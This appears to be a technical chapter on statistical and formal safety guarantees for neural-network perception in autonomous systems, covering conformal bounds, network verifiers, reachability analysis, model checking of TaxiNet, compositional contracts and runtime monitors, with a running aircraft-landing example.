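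The reported results for the second version also don't match its formula. With 10,000 calibration images, the formula should keep the error rate on CIFAR-10 below about 8%, but the paper reports 9.5–9.6%. The experiments therefore seem to have used a smaller safety correction than the one in the proof.

The full correction requires a much wider margin because it relies on Hoeffding's inequality. Suppose the runway developers have 10,000 images, accept 7,000 of them, and want at most 5% misses at 99.9% confidence. If they search a grid of 100 thresholds and 100 bounds, the formula allows only about 44 misses. If they instead choose the threshold on separate data and apply the stricter rank to the 7,000 accepted images, they can allow about 290 misses, so they get the same guarantee with a much narrower margin.

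## Proving a network's behaviour over a whole region of inputs

Conformal prediction and failure counts rely on a sample, so they cannot rule out every failure. Formal verification of a network gives a deterministic guarantee for every input in a specified set, including inputs that nobody has tried. It requires no calibration data or operational profile, but developers need the network's weights and must define both the set of inputs and the required property of the output numerically.

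### Interval propagation by hand

Take a network with one input x and two neurons:

y = ReLU(2x − 1) + ReLU(1 − x)

The function ReLU (rectified linear unit) returns its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose engineers want to prove that y ≤ 1.5 for every x from 0 to 1. Tests can't cover infinitely many values of x, but interval propagation covers them all by working out a range for each step of the calculation:

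1. 2x − 1 lies in [−1, 1], so the first neuron's output lies in [0, 1].
2. 1 − x lies in [0, 1], so the second neuron's output also lies in [0, 1].
3. The sum y therefore lies in [0, 2].

This range is correct but too loose to prove the property, because the interval calculation doesn't account for both neurons depending on the same x. For y to reach 2, both neurons would have to output 1 at once, but the first does so only at x = 1 and the second only at x = 0. The true range is [0.5, 1], because y equals 1 − x up to x = 0.5 and equals x after that.

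Engineers can tighten the result by splitting the input range and treating each part separately:

| Values of x | First neuron | Second neuron | Calculated range of y | True range of y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 to 1 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 1.5 | 0.5 to 1 |

Neither part exceeds 1.5, which completes the proof. Finer splits tighten the bound. Pieces of width 0.1 prove that y ≤ 1.1, but no finite number of pieces proves that y ≤ 1.

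Bounding each neuron by straight lines works better here. Between 0 and 1, ReLU(2x − 1) is at most x, and ReLU(1 − x) equals 1 − x, so y ≤ x + (1 − x) = 1. ReLU(2x − 1) is also at least x − 0.5, so y ≥ (x − 0.5) + (1 − x) = 0.5. These bounds give the exact range without splitting because x cancels. In larger networks, the gaps between the lines and the neurons accumulate from layer to layer, so the leading tools adjust the slopes of the lines to tighten the bounds, and split where that is not enough.

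### Complete and incomplete verifiers

An incomplete verifier calculates bounds and returns "unknown" if they are too loose. A complete verifier continues until it finds a proof or a counterexample, given enough time and memory.

Complete verification is possible for ReLU networks because each neuron is either active and outputs its input, or inactive and outputs 0. Once the verifier fixes the state of every neuron, the network is a linear function, and linear programming can check the property exactly. In the example, both neurons are active and y = x for x from 0.5 to 1, so y ≤ 1 there. If the engineers had required y ≤ 0.9, a complete verifier would have returned a counterexample such as x = 1.

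A network with n neurons has up to 2ⁿ combinations of states. For 300 neurons that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰, so a verifier must rule out nearly all of them without examining each one.

### The aircraft collision-avoidance networks

The best-known early success is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers explored replacing a lookup table of more than 2 GB with 45 networks that together need less than 3 MB. Each network has 300 ReLU neurons and takes five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. Checking a network at every grid point of the table, as in the earlier collision-avoidance example, doesn't show how it behaves between those points.

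*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) checked ten properties over continuous ranges of inputs, including the points between grid values. It got answers for nine properties, on all or most of the networks tested, but ran out of time on the tenth. The verifier allows neurons' values to violate the ReLU rule temporarily while it searches for a counterexample, then corrects them. Only after correcting a neuron five times does it split the search into two cases, one with the neuron active and one with it inactive. Splitting on about 10% of the neurons was often enough to determine the states of all the others.

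One property requires the network's score for "clear of conflict" to stay below a set value when an intruder is far away and much slower (lower scores are better). Reluplex proved this for 41 of the 45 networks in about 110 hours of computing, and ran out of time on the other four. For another property, Reluplex took 11 hours to find an input on which the network contradicted the lookup table.

How useful a proof is depends on the property that engineers write down. A third property failed on 35 networks, but Katz and colleagues report that the behaviour was acceptable. The networks tend to repeat their previous advisory, and the property had not allowed for that.

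### What verifiers can handle in 2026

Verification tools compete each year on a common set of problems. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) reports on eight teams, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports on eleven. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu queries within the limit of 116 seconds per query. One of them, PyRAT, proved the "clear of conflict" property for all 45 networks in under three seconds each, excluding start-up time.

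The overall winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with splitting. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 queries in the main track, including these:

| Task | Network parameters | Proved | Disproved | Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu advisories | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
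| Traffic signs, weights mostly ±1 | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |

Bensalem and colleagues wrote in 2023 that verifiers could handle only networks with few neurons or queries with few changing inputs. Some of the VGG-16 queries exceed those limits by letting all 150,528 pixel values vary. Network size is a poor predictor of difficulty. The transformers are roughly 2,000 times smaller than VGG-16, but they use operations that are harder to bound than ReLU. The organisers of several tasks removed easy queries, so these figures are not typical success rates.

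Most of the image tasks concern local robustness, which means that the network keeps the same answer when every pixel value of one particular image changes by at most a small amount. Each of these proofs covers only inputs close to one image, whereas ACAS Xu properties cover large regions of a five-number input space. Developers have to use sampling again to estimate what proportion of future images would have such a proof.

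One example of combining the two kinds of evidence is a classifier of small photographs in the 2026 report, which its developers trained to be easy to verify. It was right on 83.5% of 10,000 test images. For 66.0% of the test images, α,β-CROWN proved that the classifier stayed right under any change of up to 2 levels out of 255 in each colour value. If the test images are independent draws from the operational profile, the exact binomial bound gives 99.9% confidence that at least about 64.6% of future images have the same property. A similar network trained for changes of up to 8 levels was right on only 57.2% of images, with proofs for 35.5%.

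A proof's reliability also depends on the software that produced it. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or invalid counterexample; α,β-CROWN gave one. Vibecheck, which placed second, gave none, although its developers used the coding agent Claude Code to write it in two months. The organisers count a claimed proof as correct unless another tool finds a valid counterexample, which leaves some claims effectively unchecked. ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer queries, compared with the winner's 123. Those proofs may all be correct, but the designers of the task had removed nearly all queries with known counterexamples, so a false proof could easily go unnoticed. ACT received ten penalties on other tasks.

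Another problem is that many verifiers model the network using exact real numbers, while the installed network rounds its calculations. If an output is very close to a limit, rounding can move it to the other side. Ladner and colleagues want future competitions to require proofs that a separate program can check.

### NP-complete does not mean exponential time

Deciding whether a ReLU network has an input that breaks a given property is NP-complete. Katz and colleagues showed this by turning 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, into a network. In 3-SAT, each clause lists three conditions, and the question is whether some assignment of true (1) and false (0) satisfies at least one condition in every clause. For conditions q₁, q₂ and q₃, this expression is 1 if at least one is true and 0 otherwise:

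1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃)

The network adds up these values, and the sum equals the number of clauses exactly when the assignment satisfies them all. A verifier that could always find such an input, or prove that none exists, would therefore solve 3-SAT.

Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, repaired flaws in the original proof and showed that the problem remains NP-hard with one hidden layer and one output. The problem can also be hard with few inputs. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) encodes a true-or-false assignment in the base-4 digits of one number and proves that verification over such inputs is NP-complete.

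These results mean that no algorithm solves every case in polynomial time unless P = NP, but they don't show that verification must take exponential time. That stronger claim usually rested on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which said that 3-SAT needs exponential time. OpenAI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026, as Lance Fortnow discussed in "The Exponential Time Refutation" on the blog Computational Complexity (2026).

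The refutation does not yet give engineers a faster verifier. Aaronson (2026) puts the new running time for 3-SAT at roughly exp(n/√log n) for n variables. For a million variables, √log n is less than 4, so the running time is still astronomical. The speedup also helps a problem only if its translation into 3-SAT needs few extra variables. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) gives examples of graph problems whose natural translations use about n log n variables, enough to cancel the gain. The competition results are a better guide than either theory to which networks engineers can verify in practice.

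### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing certifies a region around an input without analysing the network's internal structure. Developers make many copies of an image, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, run the classifier on each copy and take the most common answer. This vote defines a "smoothed" classifier, and the certificate applies to it rather than to the original network.

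Suppose the original network gives the answer "runway" on noisy copies with probability at least p, where p is above one half. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved in 2019 that the smoothed answer then stays the same for every change to the image shorter than

radius = σΦ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. Length means the square root of the sum of squared changes to all the pixel values. In the worst case, the network's answer switches at a flat boundary at right angles to the change in the image. If noisy copies of the original image fall on the "runway" side with probability p, the boundary is σΦ⁻¹(p) away from that image. If the image were moved exactly onto the boundary, its noisy copies would get each answer half the time.

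Developers estimate p by sampling. If the network gives the same answer for all 100,000 noisy copies, the zero-failure rule gives a lower bound on p of 0.001^(1/100,000), or about 0.99993, at 99.9% confidence. At that bound, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 3.81, so with σ = 0.5 the radius is about 1.9. Using 100 times as many copies would increase the radius only to about 2.4.

The computer generates the noise itself, so the samples are independent and come from a known distribution, which developers can rarely say of camera images. The 99.9% applies to each image separately, so a few certificates may be wrong over thousands of images. The system must also use the majority vote in operation, which requires many runs of the network for each image. Heavy noise also reduces accuracy, and a certificate shows only that the answer is stable, so the answer may still be wrong.

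For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels with values from 0 to 1, a radius of 1.9 allows a uniform change of only about 1.25 levels out of 255. The same radius allows a single pixel to change from black to white, which is a change of length √3, or about 1.7.

### One sample for a whole class of specifications

Developers can also use sampling to find a specification that the system satisfies, instead of testing one they chose beforehand. But a specification chosen to fit the sample may hold only for that sample. *Probabilistic Verification of Black-Box Systems* (Blohm, 2025) addresses this by certifying a whole class of candidate specifications from a single sample.

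With probability at least 1−δ, a large enough sample contains at least one violation of each specification in the class that has a violation rate of ε or more. When it does, any specification with no violations in the sample has a violation rate below ε. This holds for all such specifications at once, so developers can choose among them after seeing the data.

The required sample size depends on ε, δ and the complexity of the class, not on the network. Complexity is measured by the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which is the size of the largest set of points in which every subset is exactly the set of violations of some rule in the class. For the runway network, developers might consider every rule of the form "if the confidence score is above c, the position error is at most t metres". That class has VC dimension 2. A standard bound from learning theory then requires about 7,600 images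 for ε = 1% and δ = 0.1%, compared with 688 for one rule fixed in advance. The larger sample lets the developers pick any c and t for which no image in the sample violates the rule.

The 1% is a share of all images, including those that score below c. If only a tenth of images score above c, up to 10% of that tenth could violate the rule.

Blohm applies the method to robustness and derives a lower limit on how far an input can change before the network's answer changes, given its confidence score. This limit is a statistical guarantee, and its meaning depends on how developers check robustness at each sampled input. If they only search for harmful changes and fail to find any, the guarantee covers only the changes that search can find, and a stronger search may find others.

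### Exact limits and average limits

Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, compares proofs with trained classifiers as ways to decide which changes a system may make to itself. Requiring a sound proof of safety ensures that no unsafe change is accepted. If safe and unsafe changes overlap in the features a classifier uses, the classifier can ensure this only by rejecting every change. For example, if the two groups follow normal distributions one standard deviation apart, a classifier that accepts one in a million unsafe changes accepts only about 0.009% of safe ones.

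Inside the domain, a proof holds for every input, while a classifier's reliability is an average over inputs. The proof that y ≤ 1.5 holds for every x from 0 to 1, however often each value occurs, but the runway network's failure rate changes with the share of hazy images.

The proof for inputs from 0 to 1 guarantees nothing outside that range. The small network still satisfies y ≤ 1.5 at x = 1.2 but violates it at x = 1.3. If 1% of inputs in use fall outside the proved region, engineers can claim only that the failure rate is at most 1%. They have to estimate that 1% by sampling, so their claim about the system in use is statistical.

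A proof can also depend on estimates. Scrivens tests a verifier that accepts a change if it is small enough, given a limit on how fast behaviour can vary with the parameters. On the language model GPT-2, with 147,456 adjustable parameters, the verifier accepted 35.2% of safe changes and no unsafe ones, but the absence of unsafe changes depends on estimated limits. The result held without estimates, using mathematically derived limits, only for up to 17,408 parameters.

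### Why a box of pixels is not fog

Local robustness proofs usually cover a "box" of images in which each pixel value can change independently by a small amount. Fog changes an image in a different way. In a simple optical model, the new value of a pixel is

t × old value + (1 − t) × brightness of the fog

where t is the share of light that gets through. Suppose a dark pixel has value 0.2 and the fog has brightness 0.8. If half the light gets through, the pixel rises to 0.5, a change of about 77 levels out of 255. A box of 2 levels, as in the photograph classifier above, would cover only fog that blocks about 1.3% of the light.

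Enlarging the box doesn't solve the problem. A box wide enough to include real fog would also include images whose pixels vary independently, some of which would no longer show a recognisable runway. The network would fail on some of these, so the verifier would correctly report a counterexample that no camera would ever record.

The competition's MetaRoom task has the same difficulty with camera movement. The leading tools settled 99 of its 100 queries, but the movements are tiny, such as a shift of 0.01 mm or a rotation of 0.00025°. The task also converts each movement into a box of pixel values, so a counterexample may be an image that no such movement produces.

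Another approach puts an image generator in front of the network and verifies the two together. One competition task uses a generator whose five inputs are the distance to a vehicle ahead and four numbers that control the surroundings. The verifier checks whether the network's distance estimate from the generated image is close to the input distance. The best tools proved 8 of the task's 21 queries and disproved 12.

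Developers of the runway system could do the same with a generator that takes fog density as an input. The proof would cover every image the generator can produce within the stated range of densities, but real fog may be patchier or lit differently. The developers would need images from real foggy approaches to learn how often it differs enough to affect the network's behaviour.

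## From component bounds to a guarantee for the whole system

The guarantees described so far apply to one input at a time, but a landing system uses many images during an approach, and the aircraft's path depends on all of them. Suppose the system uses 60 images per approach, and the runway network fails on 1% of images at each point in the approach. The share of approaches with at least one failure could be anywhere from 1% to 60%. It is 1% if the network fails on every image in one approach out of a hundred and on none in the others, 45% if failures are independent, and 60% if no approach has more than one failure.

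None of these figures is the accident rate. One wrong position estimate may do no harm if the next estimate is correct, but ten similar errors in a row could take the aircraft off the runway.

The network's errors also affect which images it receives next. Engineers call a system whose outputs affect its later inputs a closed loop. If pilots flew the approaches when the developers collected their 10,000 images, the images show the runway from a pilot's path. A network that steers the aircraft may push it to one side, where the camera captures the runway from angles rare in the calibration data. The measured failure rate may then be wrong even for a single image.

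The effect of a perception error depends on the controller, which turns the estimated position into a steering command. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2025) compares controllers for a simulated taxiing aircraft that estimates its position from a wing-mounted camera. Under worst-case perception errors, one controller kept the aircraft within 10 m of the centre line. Another, which reacted more strongly to sideways errors, over-corrected and drove the aircraft off the runway.

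### Dividing the miss rate among time steps

A trajectory is the sequence of states a system passes through in one run. To guarantee a whole trajectory, developers first need an error bound that holds at every step. The simplest method divides the permitted miss rate among the steps, as with the four sides of the runway box. This works because of the union bound: the probability of a miss at one or more steps is at most the sum of the steps' miss rates. For 95% coverage over 90 steps, each step can have a miss rate of

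5% / 90 = 1/1,800

Each calibration trajectory supplies one error for each step. By the conformal rank rule, n trajectories give a finite bound only if n+1 is at least 1,800, so the developers need at least 1,799 trajectories. With exactly 1,799, the bound at each step is the largest error recorded at that step, so a single unusual image can determine it.

The union bound is also looser than necessary when a large error at one step usually continues into the next, because it adds the probabilities of both misses even though they tend to occur together. Developers can avoid both problems by treating the whole trajectory as one calibration example and using its largest error as the score. A finite 95% bound then requires only 19 trajectories. Steps within a trajectory depend on one another, but *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets* (2025) notes that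 trajectories with independent random starts and disturbances are independent, and therefore exchangeable.

The drawback is that the time step with the largest errors sets the bound for every step. If the runway network is sometimes wrong by 25 m at 3 nautical miles but never by more than 1 m near touchdown, the bound is about 25 m throughout. Matthew Cleaveland and colleagues published a method in 2024 that gives each time step its own weight, chosen using separate trajectories, so the bound can be smaller at steps where errors are usually small. However, the time step predicts the error poorly if two vehicles reach the same difficult corner at different times.

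### Bounding the error by region

Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, let the bound depend on the system's state, such as its position, instead of the time. They replace the camera and network with a simple relation:

estimate = true value + error

They assume that engineers know the controller and the dynamics, the equations that give the next state from the current state and the command. Only the perception error is unknown. Their method works as follows:

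1. Run the complete system many times from random starting states, and record the true states and the network's estimates.
2. Use some of these trajectories to divide the state space into regions. A search algorithm looks for boundaries that give small error bounds, with priority to regions the system visits often and to early steps, because early errors have longest to grow.
3. Divide the total miss rate of 5% among the regions.
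4. For each remaining trajectory and each region, find the largest error the network made while the system was in that region. Use these errors to set a conformal bound for the region.
5. Starting from the set of all permitted initial states, calculate a set that contains every state the system could reach after one step if its errors stay within the bounds. Repeat for every step.
6. Check whether any of these reachable sets includes an unsafe state.

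The union bound now covers a few regions instead of 90 steps. Splitting the allowed miss rate equally among seven regions gives each 1/140, so 139 trajectories are enough for finite bounds. *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Waite, Geng and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the work, used equal shares. The later version can give a larger share to regions with large errors, which tightens their bounds.

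The system can leave its reachable sets only if some earlier error exceeded its bound. At least 95% of trajectories contain no such error, so at least 95% stay inside the sets throughout. This argument holds even though errors affect later images, because the recorded trajectories already include that feedback. As in ordinary conformal prediction, the 95% is only an average over calibration sets unless the developers use a stricter rank in each region.

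### Reachable sets by hand

In this invented example, an aircraft starts up to 10 m from the centre line. At each step, the controller removes half of the offset that the network reports. If the true offset is x and the error is v, the next offset is

x − 0.5(x + v) = 0.5x − 0.5v

Suppose the error is at most 4 m when the aircraft is more than 5 m from the centre line, and at most 1 m when it is closer. The largest possible offset is then:

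| Step | One bound of 4 m everywhere | Bounds of 4 m and 1 m by region |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 m | 10 m |
| 1 | 7 m | 7 m |
| 2 | 5.5 m | 5.5 m |
| 3 | 4.75 m | 4.75 m |
| 4 | 4.38 m | 2.88 m |
| 5 | 4.19 m | 1.94 m |

The limit never falls below 4 m with one bound but approaches 1 m with two. After step 2, the reachable set lies partly inside the 5 m boundary and partly outside it, so the calculation has to treat each part as a separate branch. In larger problems, the number of branches can grow exponentially. Geng and colleagues therefore cap it. When the calculation exceeds the cap, they group branches with nearby midpoints and replace each group with one set that encloses all of them. The result is still valid but looser, because the enclosing set may contain states that none of its branches could reach.

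### Results for a mountain car and a racing car

Mountain car is a standard test problem in which an underpowered car has to roll up one hill to gain enough speed to climb another. Geng and colleagues used one network to estimate the car's position from an image and another to control it. They simulated 4,000 trajectories of 90 steps. They used 500 to choose the regions, 1,500 to set the bounds and 2,000 to test them, with a target of 95%. They compared their bounds with the time-based method from 2024:

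| Bounds | Sum of set widths over all steps | Test trajectories with every error in bounds | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 regions | 4.36 | 95.2% | 256 hours |
| 4 regions | 5.27 | 95.4% | 107 hours |
| 2 regions | 9.85 | 95.1% | 116 hours |
| Time-based, best result | 5.51 | 94.2% | 48 hours |

Using seven regions made the sets 21% narrower than the best time-based sets, but verification took more than five times as long. With only two or three regions, the sets were wider than the best time-based sets. The difference between 95.2% and 94.2% is weak evidence that one method covers more trajectories, because each figure has a standard error of about half a percentage point.

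The experiment also does not show that the guarantee survives a change in conditions. Geng and colleagues trained the position network on sharp images with varying contrast, then blurred the images in all 4,000 trajectories, which they describe as a distribution shift. But the calibration and test trajectories had the same blur, so the bounds should have held. A test of the guarantee under changed conditions would add the blur after calibration.

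The second experiment simulated a one-tenth-scale racing car that uses a laser scanner to take a corner. Its controller always steers fully left or fully right, depending on the sign of the estimated error. The best regional bounds gave reachable sets with a total area of 2.456 m², only slightly less than the 2.469 m² for the best time-based bounds. The regional bounds guaranteed that the car stays at least 20.95 cm from the walls, while no time-based bounds guaranteed 20 cm. Errors stayed within the regional bounds on 97.5% of test trajectories, well above the target, probably because the union bound over nine regions is conservative.

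Most branches in this experiment came from the controller switching between left and right. With a cap of 25 branches, verification took 49 hours and proved a distance of 9 cm. With a cap of 100, it took 109 hours and proved the full 20.95 cm. A cap of 500 took 336 hours and did not increase the distance.

Counting failures in the same data could give a much tighter bound on the rate of unsafe runs. If none of 2,000 test trajectories were unsafe, the zero-failure rule would put that rate below about 0.15% at 95% confidence, compared with the 5% that the reachable sets allow. But as long as the errors stay within their bounds, the reachable sets cover every permitted starting state, including ones that random tests would rarely pick. They also show how close the car can come to a wall, and engineers can check a new safety limit against them without running more tests.

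### What the reachable sets depend on

The reachable sets are only as accurate as the equations used to compute them. The racing-car model assumes the tyres never slip, so the proof does not cover a skid. Engineers who don't know the dynamics can fit a model and calibrate its prediction error instead. *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* (2026) does this with a least-squares model. In its experiments, the resulting sets kept their coverage when the controller and starting states changed, while sets calibrated directly on recorded states did not.

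The regional perception bounds may not hold if the controller changes. Waite and colleagues assume that the final system uses the same controller that produced the recorded trajectories, and leave other cases to future work. With a new controller, the system could spend more time in the part of a region where the network's errors are largest.

Some engineers also model the camera. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) replaces it with a learned model that produces observations from the system's state and some random inputs. The procedure first simulates many starting states to find failures with little computation, then calculates bounds for the rest. As with the fog generator in the previous section, the proof covers only the observations that the learned model can produce.

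### Model checking and the TaxiNet studies

Reachability analysis allows for the worst error within the bounds at every step, even if large errors are rare. Probabilistic model checking uses the frequency of each error to calculate how likely the system is to fail. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) applies this method to an experimental Boeing system that keeps an aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. A network called TaxiNet estimates the aircraft's sideways position and heading from a camera image. The aircraft should never be more than 8 m from the line or turn more than 35° away from it.

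Păsăreanu and colleagues divided position into five classes and heading into three. Using 11,108 labelled images, they counted how often TaxiNet reported each class for each true class. They then replaced the camera and network with a random draw with the same frequencies, and added simple models of the controller and the aircraft. The result is a Markov chain, a random process in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current state. The program PRISM calculates the probability that the chain reaches a failure.

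TaxiNet reported the correct position class for 62% of images and the correct heading class for 70%. When the aircraft was pointing straight ahead, TaxiNet reported that it was pointing left 30% of the time. The published model is simple enough to show by hand how such errors combine:

1. The aircraft starts on the centre line, pointing straight ahead. With probability 26.6%, TaxiNet's estimates make the controller turn right, which leaves the aircraft right of the line and pointing right.
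2. From there, the estimates make the controller turn right again with probability 3.7%, and the aircraft exceeds the 35° limit.

The product, about 1%, is the modelled aircraft's chance of failing this way after only two steering decisions. In this model every turn moves the aircraft by a whole class, so the figure is not an estimate for a real aircraft.

The frequencies are estimates, so Păsăreanu and colleagues used a second tool to calculate confidence intervals for the failure probability. That tool could not handle more than four steps within two hours, while PRISM took less than a tenth of a second for 30 steps without the intervals. The researchers also left out any error they had not observed. For example, none of the 2,101 images of an aircraft pointing left produced the estimate "right", but by the zero-failure rule the true probability of that error could still be as high as 0.14%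 at 95% confidence.

### Intervals and the worst probability of failure

An interval Markov decision process represents this uncertainty with a range for each probability instead of a single number. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) calculates the ranges with exact binomial limits and divides the permitted error probability among the possible estimates. The model checker then calculates the highest failure probability that values within the ranges can produce. If the ranges contain the true probabilities, the system's failure probability is no higher than this. Peper and colleagues also estimate how likely a new environment is to fit the same ranges.

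Suppose a car stops in time if it detects an obstacle in at least one of three images, and tests put the probability of a miss between 1% and 3% per image. In the worst case, the probability is 3% each time, so the probability of three misses is 0.03³, or 27 in a million.

Besides sampling error, an estimated probability may be wrong because perception varies within each class, as Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*. Suppose one class covers obstacles 10 to 20 m away, and the network detects 99% of those at 10 m but only 90% at 20 m. A narrow range around the average of about 95% would be wrong for a car that always takes its image at 20 m. Cleaveland and colleagues fit a curve to estimate how detection changes within a class and widen the range accordingly. In simulated tests of automatic braking with the object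 detector YOLO11, their failure estimates were cautious enough, unlike those of simpler methods. The result still depends on how well the curve fits.

Neither correction accounts for errors that persist from one image to the next. The calculation for three misses multiplies 3% by itself, which is valid only if misses in different images are independent. If a pedestrian's dark coat hides them in one image, it probably hides them in the next two as well. The probability of three misses could then be as high as 3%, about 1,100 times the calculated figure. Wider ranges don't solve this, because after one miss the probability of another may be far outside the range. Geng and colleagues avoid the problem by taking their scores from whole trajectories.

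Developers can model the conditions that cause errors to persist. In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025), Watson, Alur and colleagues found that TaxiNet's heading output was correct for 91.25% of bright images but only 53.87% of dark ones. They built a separate Markov chain for each condition and joined the chains in sequence. For each stretch of taxiway and each starting state, they calculated the probability of failure and the probability of ending in each safe state.

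For example, suppose a bright stretch has a 0.1% chance of failure, and leaves the aircraft centred 90% of the time and off-centre 9.9% of the time. A dark stretch follows, with a 1% chance of failure from the centre and 10% from off-centre. The total is

0.1% + 0.9 × 1% + 0.099 × 10% = 1.99%

Adding the two failure rates for a centred aircraft would give only 1.1%. Watson and colleagues also derive limits that hold for any order of bright and dark stretches. But the method covers only conditions the developers have listed. If dirt on the camera causes errors in both bright and dark stretches, each chain still treats those errors as independent.

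### Combining proofs and tests through contracts

A complete vehicle also contains parts that engineers can prove correct and parts whose manufacturers supply their own guarantees. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that combines these kinds of evidence using contracts, which state what a component guarantees if certain assumptions hold. The evidence for a contract can be a proof checked by the program Lean, simulated tests, or a stated assumption.

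The main example is an automatic braking system with three distance sensors. The manufacturers guarantee the radar when the car in front is at least 1.8 m wide, and the laser in weather without rain or snow. Nobody guarantees the third sensor, a camera. The system uses the median of the three readings. When the radar and laser are both within 0.1 m of the true distance, the median must be too, because it always lies between their readings or equals one of them. This proves the perception contract for the 35% of scenes in which both manufacturers' conditions hold, so the tool can use all its simulation time on the other 65%. Another proof shows that the controller always brakes when the measured distance is too short.

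To combine two contracts that hold with probabilities of at least p₁ and p₂, at confidence levels c₁ and c₂, ScenicProver uses

probability that both hold ≥ p₁ + p₂ − 1, at confidence c₁ × c₂

The first part is the union bound again, since the permitted failure rates add up. The second assumes that the two pieces of evidence are independent. Vin and colleagues assumed that the brakes respond correctly in 99% of runs, at 99.9% confidence. After eight hours of simulation they obtained:

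| | Tests only | Proof for some scenes, tests for the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Runs counted | 3,594 | 5,519 |
| Runs simulated | 3,594 | 3,643 |
| Perception failures | 220 (6.1%) | 197 (3.6%) |
| Lower limit for perception, at 99.9% confidence | 92.55% | 95.59% |
| Lower limit for the whole system, at 99.8% confidence | 91.55% | 94.59% |

The improvement of 3 percentage points is probably misleading. Both columns estimate the perception failure rate over all scenes, so 6.1% and 3.6% should differ only by chance, but they are more than five standard errors apart. Either the two sets of runs used different mixtures of scenes, or the simulated sensors also failed in conditions where the proof relies on them. If the sensors failed in those conditions, the limit of 94.59% would have no valid basis. If the failure rate had stayed at 6.1%, the larger number of runs would have raised the limit by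 only about 0.3 points.

Their other example, a drone that flies along a wall in wind, has no such discrepancy. A proof covered the 53% of scenes in which all the components were within their rated conditions, and no simulated run failed. Tests alone gave a lower limit of 99.61% on the success rate from 1,752 runs. With the proof, 1,738 simulated runs counted as 3,718, and the limit rose to 99.81% at the same 99.9% confidence. This halved the permitted failure rate for the same simulation time. Vin and colleagues spent a long time writing the braking proofs by hand, but the coding agent Claude Code wrote the drone proofs in a few minutes. Lean checks both sets of proofs, so readers don't have to trust whoever wrote them.

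### What is lost when the pieces are combined

Combining evidence lowers confidence only slightly when each piece has a high confidence level. If two bounds each have 99.9% confidence, then both hold with at least 99.8% confidence, even if they aren't independent, because their error probabilities of 0.1% add up to at most 0.2%. The permitted failure rates are a larger problem because they also add up across components. If twenty components each work in 99% of runs, the whole system is guaranteed to work in only 80% of runs.

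To guarantee that the whole system works in at least 99% of runs, developers would have to show that each of the 20 components works in at least 99.95%. At 99.9% confidence overall, this would take about 19,800 failure-free tests of each component, compared with 688 of the complete system. Splitting a system into parts therefore saves testing only if proofs or existing evidence cover some of the parts, or if developers can reuse results when they change a single component.

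The result also depends on every assumption in the contracts. Vin and colleagues' braking guarantee is that the car stays more than 5 m behind the one in front, assuming the car in front never slows down faster than the following car can brake. A contract counts as satisfied whenever its assumptions fail, so a run in which the car in front hits a barrier and stops instantly would count as a success even if the following car crashed into it. Results from simulated tests apply only to the simulator, and Vin and colleagues leave the gap between simulation and reality to future work.

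## Checking during operation that the guarantee still applies

All the guarantees described so far depend on assumptions that can fail once the system is in use. If snow covers the runway, a bound calculated from summer images no longer applies, and engineers cannot tell this from the bound. They therefore add a runtime monitor, which checks the assumptions during operation, and a fallback that takes over when a check fails. The fallback may be a simpler controller that engineers have verified, a fixed manoeuvre such as braking to a stop, or a person, as in the runway example, where the crew takes over.

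A monitor can compare measured conditions, such as visibility and altitude, with the limits of the operating environment. It can also check whether an input resembles the calibration data, or predict whether the whole system is about to become unsafe. A confidence threshold can't replace these checks, because a network may give a high score to an input unlike any in its training data.

### Declared conditions

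Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance describe a monitor for a self-parking car in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025). They work backwards from a collision with a pedestrian to the conditions that could cause it, such as fog, rain, poor light and speed, and divide each condition into measurable ranges. Fog, for instance, has five classes, from visibility above 1,610 m to below 60 m.

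During operation, the car enters its measurements into a Bayesian network, a set of variables linked by conditional probabilities. The network combines these measurements with the object detector's uncertainty and the quality of the detector's training and test data to produce a confidence score. The probabilities start as expert judgements, so the score is not a statistical guarantee unless developers check it against observed failures.

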